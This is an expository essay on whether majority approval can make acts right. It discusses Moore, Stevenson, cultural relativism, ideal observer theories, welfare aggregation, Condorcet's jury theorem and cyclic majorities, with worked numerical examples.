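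Stevenson (1942), in *Moore's Arguments Against Certain Forms of Ethical Naturalism*, traced the first argument to a confusion about the word "I". On the definition Moore was attacking, "right" contains a hidden "I", which refers to whoever is speaking. It refers to Ann when she calls the shift right and to Bob when he calls it wrong. But when Moore concludes that the shift is both right and wrong, the "I" refers to Moore, so he is saying that he both approves and disapproves of it. That doesn't follow from Ann's approval and Bob's disapproval. Similarly, Ann can truly say "I am hungry" and Bob "I am not hungry" without anyone being both hungry and not hungry.

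Stevenson answered the sugar argument by saying that attitudes can conflict even when beliefs don't, which he called *disagreement in attitude*. Hare later said the same of the missionary and the islanders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his example of two people who want to dine together, one at a restaurant with music and the other at a quiet one. Stevenson thought most moral disputes also involve disagreement in belief. A union and a company arguing over wages may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, but their moral dispute ends only when they want the same thing.

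According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore at first conceded that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own. He soon returned to his earlier position and said he couldn't imagine why he had considered giving it up.

Stevenson was right about the hidden "I", and his account of disagreement is at least partly right. In *Objections To Subjectivism Are Terrible*, the blogger travistalks cites experiments by Khoo and Knobe in which people thought two sides could disagree without one rejecting a statement the other accepts. But the blogger concedes that two people arguing about abortion may well say that at least one of them must have a false belief, which would be a problem for subjectivists. People choosing a restaurant together don't usually think one of them must have a false belief.

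### "My society approves of it"

Moore considered the view that a person who calls an act right is saying that most members of his society have a certain feeling towards acts of that kind. On this view, moral claims are about the feelings of a majority rather than those of the speaker. Two members of the same society can then contradict each other, since they may have different beliefs about what most members feel. But people from different societies still can't contradict each other, and an act that one society approves of and another condemns is still both right and wrong.

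Moore added an objection that works even within one society. A man may be certain that his society does not approve of an act and still think the act is right. The first person to oppose slavery in a slave-owning society, for example, knew that her neighbours approved of it and still thought it wrong. So thinking that an act is right can't merely be thinking that one's society approves of it.

As Moore recognized, this shows only that "right" doesn't mean "approved by my society". Everything a society approves of might still happen to be right. But he thought that once people see that rightness and approval are different, they have no reason to expect them always to coincide.

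Cultural relativists do not always make a claim about meaning. *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, quotes the sociologist William Graham Sumner on a society's customs, or folkways: "In the folkways, whatever is, is right." If Sumner was right, an Indian woman who wonders whether the caste system is just only has to check whether it fits her society's moral code. Social reform also becomes hard to understand. Martin Luther King could ask Americans to live up to their ideals, but anyone who challenged the ideals themselves would be mistaken by definition.

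A relativist can reply that most successful reformers appeal to ideals their society already has. A country that believes in equality and practises segregation is failing by its own standard. This is a good reply in King's case, but it doesn't work for a reformer whose society has no such ideal.

The difficulty is greater if the standard is what most people approve of. Suppose 60 people in a society of 100 approve of its caste system and 40 disapprove, and reformers then persuade eleven of the 60 that it is wrong. When each of the first ten changes her mind, those who disapprove are still not a majority, so her new belief isn't true. The eleventh makes the caste system wrong just by changing her mind. None of them could have discovered that it was wrong before then, because it wasn't yet wrong.

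### A majority of whom?

A relativist also has to say which group's majority counts. In *The problems with moral subjectivism*, Seow Hon Tan (2017) asks whether a mixed country's norms are those of its majority. If so, relativists who want to respect every culture end up ignoring the cultures of minorities.

Tan imagines two neighbouring countries. Country A has a majority of race X and a minority of race Y, and Country B has the reverse. The government of Country A decides to kill its Y citizens, saying that by its own norms they are not fully human. The government of Country B wants to stop it. Country A can't object that outsiders have to respect its norms, because that rule would apply to every culture, whether or not the culture accepted it. Tan concludes that relativists have nothing to say to each other once their norms conflict.

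Suppose that Country A has 70 million X citizens and 30 million Y citizens, that Country B has 20 million and 80 million, and that everyone sides with their own race. The killing wins by 70 million to 30 million in Country A, but loses by 110 million to 90 million across both countries. If the majority decides what is right, whether the killing is right depends on whether Country B's citizens are counted too. The two populations can't settle that by voting, because they would first have to know who may vote.

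Some relativists would answer that Tan has chosen the wrong kind of relativism. travistalks distinguishes *agent relativism*, on which an act is right if it fits the standards of whoever does it, from *appraiser relativism*, on which people who judge an act apply their own standards. Only an agent relativist has to say that a racist acts rightly by living up to racist standards. An appraiser relativist in Country B can call the killing wrong and send an army to stop it. She doesn't have to be tolerant, since on her view tolerance is no more binding than any other value.

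This is a good answer to the charge that relativists must tolerate anything. Tan is also too quick to say that discussion breaks down, because Country B could still point out that Country A's beliefs about race are false. But if the appraiser's standards are those of her society, the lone opponent of slavery is still mistaken. If they are her own, she can truly call slavery wrong, but the truth of her claim doesn't depend on the majority's view. The form of subjectivism that deals best with reformers therefore gives no special authority to what most people think.

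### "Most people who ever live approve of it"

The problem of choosing a group disappears if the group includes everyone. Moore considered the view that an act is right if an absolute majority of mankind, past, present and future, has a certain feeling towards acts of its kind. He didn't know whether anyone had explicitly held this view, but he thought some philosophers had argued as if it were true. They tried to show that people are generally pleased with acts that produce the most pleasure, and treated this as proof that such acts are right.

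This view avoids the contradictions that Moore found in the others. More than half of all the people who ever live can't approve of a kind of act while more than half simply disapprove of it, so no act is both right and wrong. People from different societies can also contradict each other, because they are all talking about the same majority. Everyone alive today could be wrong, since most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. The standard is objective in that sense, but it is useless in practice because we can't know what those people will approve of.

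Moore repeated his earlier objection that a man may be sure an act is right while doubting whether most of mankind approves of it. This again concerns only what people mean by "right", so someone could answer that rightness turned out to be majority approval, as water turned out to be H2O.

Moore's other objection is better because it doesn't depend on meaning. He held that if it is ever right to choose one set of effects over another, it is right whenever the choice is exactly the same, in any conceivable universe. This is false if approval makes acts right. There could be a universe in which slaves suffer just as they did in ours, but most people who ever live approve of slavery and would never change their minds. On the majority view, slavery is right in that universe, but most people would say that the majority there is wrong.

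A defender could reply that "right" refers to what the majority in *our* universe approves of, wherever the act takes place. Slavery would then be wrong in the imagined universe too. But its inhabitants could define "right" by their own majority, and nothing would make our definition better than theirs. Whole societies can be wrong about what most of mankind approves of, but it is still a fact about how people feel, so a standard based on it is a form of subjectivism with a very large group.

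### Do subjectivists have to count heads?

Mark Tan, in *An Argument Against Ethical Subjectivism* (2015), begins by observing that people don't usually have serious debates about mere preferences, and that when they argue about ethics they believe they are defending an objective truth. If there is no such truth, no view in a moral dispute is more correct than another, and the subjectivist can only appeal to how many people hold each view. But an argument doesn't get stronger when more people accept it, so if Ann has a bad argument for the night shift, it is still bad after 59 other people have repeated it.

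Tan is right about arguments, but a subjectivist doesn't have to settle disputes by majority preference. She can try to change Bob's beliefs about how loud the factory is, or show him that his attitudes conflict, since he also wants the jobs that the night shift would bring. If that fails, she can keep working for what she cares about, even if nobody agrees with her. She has to treat the majority as correct only if she thinks that every dispute must have a correct side, which she denies. People also argue seriously about preferences when they have to act together, as couples do when they choose where to live.

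The number of people who agree can still be evidence. If 60 people separately add up a long bill and get the same answer, that is a good reason to think the answer is correct, even though none of them has a new argument. But their agreement is evidence only because the bill has a correct total, so a subjectivist who gives weight to numbers for this reason has given up subjectivism.

### What better-informed people would approve of

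Most subjectivists appeal to the attitudes people would have in better conditions, because the attitudes people actually have may come from ignorance or prejudice. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is wrong if an *ideal observer*, who knows everything and is disinterested and dispassionate, would disapprove of it. Ronald Milo proposed in 1995 that moral facts depend on what an idealised group of rational people would agree to.

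These theories avoid the worst results of counting actual approval. A majority's approval of slavery doesn't count if it depends on false beliefs about slaves. Moore had objected to theories that identify right and wrong with God's commands, on the grounds that people who don't believe in God still believe in right and wrong. Firth could accept this, because his theory concerns how an ideal observer *would* react if there were one, and so doesn't require the observer to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Firth called his theory objectivist for this reason, though the encyclopedia classes it with non-objectivist views.

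The encyclopedia describes a dilemma for all such theories. If a single ideal observer sets the standard for everyone, it is unclear why anyone should care what this imaginary person thinks. Stealing a newspaper might displease Firth's observer, but it might delight drunken Vikings and shame a medieval samurai, and calling one of these reactions "moral wrongness" doesn't make it matter. If the standard is instead what *I* would approve of after full reflection, I can more easily see why I should care. But your ideal self may disagree with mine, and then the same act is right relative to me and wrong relative to you.

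A vote among the ideal selves wouldn't help. If they all agreed, asking one of them would be enough. If they disagreed even though each knew everything relevant, it is hard to see why the view of 60 percent should make an act right when the view of the other 40 percent does not.

We can also ask why an ideal observer disapproves of anything. Suppose the observer condemns torture because it sees how bad the victim's pain is. Then the pain was bad before the observer reacted, and the observer only recognizes this. If the observer has no such reason, its disapproval seems arbitrary. A defender of the ideal observer theory can reply that disinterested people who vividly imagined the pain would be unable to approve of torture, and that nothing deeper explains why torture is wrong. This reply is coherent, but it makes morality depend on how such people happen to react.

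### Is a welfare measure subjectivist too?

A defender of majority preference can reply that welfare measures are open to the same charge of subjectivism. If desire theorists are right about well-being, a welfare measure has to add up satisfied preferences. Preferences are attitudes, so the measure may seem as subjectivist as a vote.

As with suffering that depends on the sufferer's attitude, the answer is to separate an act's effects on people from their judgements of it, even when the same people are affected and judging. The neighbours' wish to sleep is a fact about what the night shift does to them, just like the number of decibels in their bedrooms. The opinion that their sleep doesn't matter is a judgement about the shift. A welfare measure includes the wish but not the opinion. If all 100 people in the town, including the neighbours, came to believe that frustrating people's wishes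 does no harm, a defender of the measure would say they were all wrong, while a subjectivist would have to say that the belief had become true for them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elizabeth Tropman's (2018) attempt to define this distinction exactly. Roughly, the fact that something has a moral property is objective if it doesn't depend *only* on somebody's attitude to that thing or opinion about whether it has the property. The rightness of an act that maximises happiness passes this test, because it also depends on how much happiness the alternatives would produce. The same is true if the act maximises total preference satisfaction instead.

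However, claims about what is good for one person may fail the test. On the simplest preference theory, whether a quiet night is good for Ann depends only on whether she wants one. Someone who accepts this theory could consistently say that what is good for each person depends on that person's attitudes, while the right way to treat them all does not. This view differs from the claim that whatever the majority approves of is right.

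The line between wishes and opinions is harder to draw when people have wishes about how others live. Suppose ten people in a town belong to a minority religion and the other 90 want them to stop practising it. If each believer's wish to continue has a strength of 8 and each opposing wish has a strength of 1, the totals are 80 for the believers and 90 for the others. A measure that counts every preference will then favour a ban, only because most people disapprove of the religion.

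A defender could count only the preferences people have about their own lives, which would leave the believers with 80 against nothing. That seems fairer, but it relies on a moral judgement about which preferences deserve to count. A hedonist would ignore preferences and count only how people feel, but she would still have to count any distress the 90 felt at seeing the believers pray. In both cases the rule for adding up welfare is meant to hold whatever anyone thinks of it, but what it recommends can still depend on what the majority approves of.

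### When the majority gains and the total falls

A majority can also choose the option with lower total welfare even when everyone votes in their own interest and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the night shift would make 60 people slightly better off by raising their wages but make the 40 who live near the factory considerably worse off.

| Group | People | Change for each | Change in total | Vote |
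|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60 | +1 | +60 | For |
| Neighbours | 40 | −3 | −120 | Against |
| Whole town | 100 | | −60 | Passes 60 to 40 |

The shift wins by 20 votes but lowers total welfare by 60 units, because a vote records whether each person gains or loses, but not how much. If each neighbour lost only 1 unit, the shift would still win and would raise the total by 20 units. If each lost 1.5 units, the total wouldn't change. Majority voting is therefore a fair guide to total welfare when people have about the same amount at stake, but a bad one when a minority has much more to lose.

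If the units were pounds, the town could do better than the vote. The neighbours could each pay £2.25, enough to give each worker £1.50 for dropping the proposal. Each worker would then gain more than from the night shift, and each neighbour would lose less. But people can't hand over happiness or a night's sleep, and the neighbours may be too poor to pay.

The figures also can't be compared unless one person's unit is the same size as another's, which is hard to establish. This gives some people a reason to prefer voting, which counts everyone equally without measuring anyone's feelings. But counting votes equally doesn't show that everyone has the same amount at stake.

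The result would be different if people voted on another question. If all 100 were utilitarians who knew these figures, and the town asked them which policy was best overall, they would reject the night shift by 100 to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out a similar ambiguity in presidential elections, where the question may be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Nobody can say what a correct result would be until voters know which question they are answering.

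### When a majority is evidence

If voters are all answering a question that has a correct answer, there is a mathematical argument for trusting the majority. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785. His *jury theorem* concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct whatever the voters decide. It makes two assumptions:

1. Each voter has the same chance of being right, and this chance is above 50%.
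2. The voters are independent, so that whether one of them is right has no bearing on whether another is.

The theorem then states that a majority's chance of being right increases with the number of voters (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

Suppose three voters are each right 55% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or about 17%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41%. So the majority is right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than one voter. Larger groups do much better, unless the voters are wrong more often than not.

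| Number of voters | Majority correct if each is right 55% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Hawthorne's *Probabilistic Logic of Majority Judgments* uses stronger versions of the theorem to argue that, at least in some cases, the purpose of a vote is to identify which policy will best promote the public good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group will almost certainly be right if its members are reliable enough on average, even if many of them are more likely to be wrong than right.

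In a small group, however, adding weaker voters can make the majority less accurate. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and two other people are each right 60% of the time. If the three vote independently, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so they would do better to follow the expert. But they can do that only if they can tell who the expert is, which is hard in ethics.

Real voters aren't independent either. A secret ballot prevents them from copying each other, but they still read the same newspapers, hear the same witnesses and grow up with the same ideas. Suppose that good information reaches the whole town two-thirds of the time, and each voter is then right 65% of the time. The other third of the time, the information is misleading and each voter is right only 35% of the time. On average, each voter is still right 55% of the time. But a majority of 101 voters, or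 even of a million, will now be right only about 67% of the time, because the majority is almost always right when the information is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading.

People in a slave-owning society learn about slavery from the same parents, priests and books, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be. The theorem also doesn't show whether people are right about morality more than half the time, which is as hard to test as moral expertise. If Sinhababu is right that moral error is widespread, people may be right less than half the time on some questions, and majority support for an answer would then be evidence against it.

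The theorem also requires the correct answer to be independent of the vote. According to the encyclopedia, this doesn't require moral realism. The correct answer might depend on standards that a society had settled before the vote. But if the vote itself made the answer correct, the voters could not be right 55% or 45% of the time, because there would be no correct answer until they had voted.

### When the majority goes round in a circle

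With three or more options, the majority's preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose a three-member council can afford only one of a clinic, a library or a park. The table shows how each member ranks the options, with invented numbers for how much welfare the member would gain from each.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Clinic (9) | Library (3) | Park (0) |
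| Bob | Library (4) | Park (3) | Clinic (0) |
| Carol | Park (4) | Clinic (2) | Library (0) |

Ann and Carol prefer the clinic to the library, and Ann and Bob prefer the library to the park. But Bob and Carol prefer the park to the clinic, so the council's majority preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is consistent.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result. If the council first votes between the clinic and the library, the clinic wins and then loses to the park. If it starts with the library and the park, the library wins and then loses to the clinic. If it starts with the park and the clinic, the park wins and then loses to the library.

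Majority preferences can be circular, which is a serious problem for the view that one outcome is better than another *because* most people prefer it. If most people prefer a clinic to a library, the library to a park, and the park to the clinic, then the view implies that each is better than one of the others and worse than the other. Including all of mankind doesn't remove the problem, since majority preferences can be circular however large the group is. The majority view that Moore considered doesn't imply that one act is both right and wrong, but it can still imply a circular ranking of three outcomes.

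A welfare measure can't produce a circular ranking, because it gives each outcome a number, and numbers can always be put in order. Here the clinic scores 11 and the other two projects score 7 each. But the measure avoids the circle only by using information about how much each person gains, which the votes leave out and which is hard to get. Someone who doubts that gains have such sizes has no better way to rank the three projects, and may have to accept that none of them is best.

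### Deciding fairly without claiming to be right

Circular majorities are less troubling if a vote is only a way to reach a decision. The council can choose the order of its votes by lot, so that nobody can rig it, and build whichever project wins without having to claim that it is better than the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this procedural view, that voting is for respecting people's right to take part and reaching legitimate decisions, with the view that voting is for finding the truth. David Estlund combines parts of both. He grants that some citizens may be better judges than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people they ruled over could fairly object to their rule.

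When the town votes on its night shift, every resident has the same say, neither option starts with an advantage, and one person changing her mind can change the result. A coin toss would also treat the two sides equally, but its result wouldn't depend on what anyone wanted or thought. These features of the vote are good reasons to accept the result, and they are just as good if the 60 who won are mistaken about what is right.

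Accepting a vote as fair involves the moral belief that people who must live under a decision should have an equal say in it. The town can't justify this belief by voting on it, because someone who doubted that majorities should decide would have no reason to accept the result. A realist and a subjectivist can both accept the vote without settling their disagreement about morality. The realist can say that the belief is true whatever anyone thinks of it, and the subjectivist can say that she and her neighbours are committed to it.

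The procedure also has limits. Most people think a vote can decide when a factory may run, but not whether doctors may infect someone who has refused to join a trial. They may disagree about where the limit lies, but they can't find it just by counting votes, because the question is which matters a majority may decide.

A neighbour who loses by 60 to 40 can therefore accept that the town decided fairly, put up with the noise, and still say the decision was wrong. If the majority's approval made things right, she would be contradicting herself. Because it doesn't, she can ask for another vote next year and try to persuade eleven people to change their minds.
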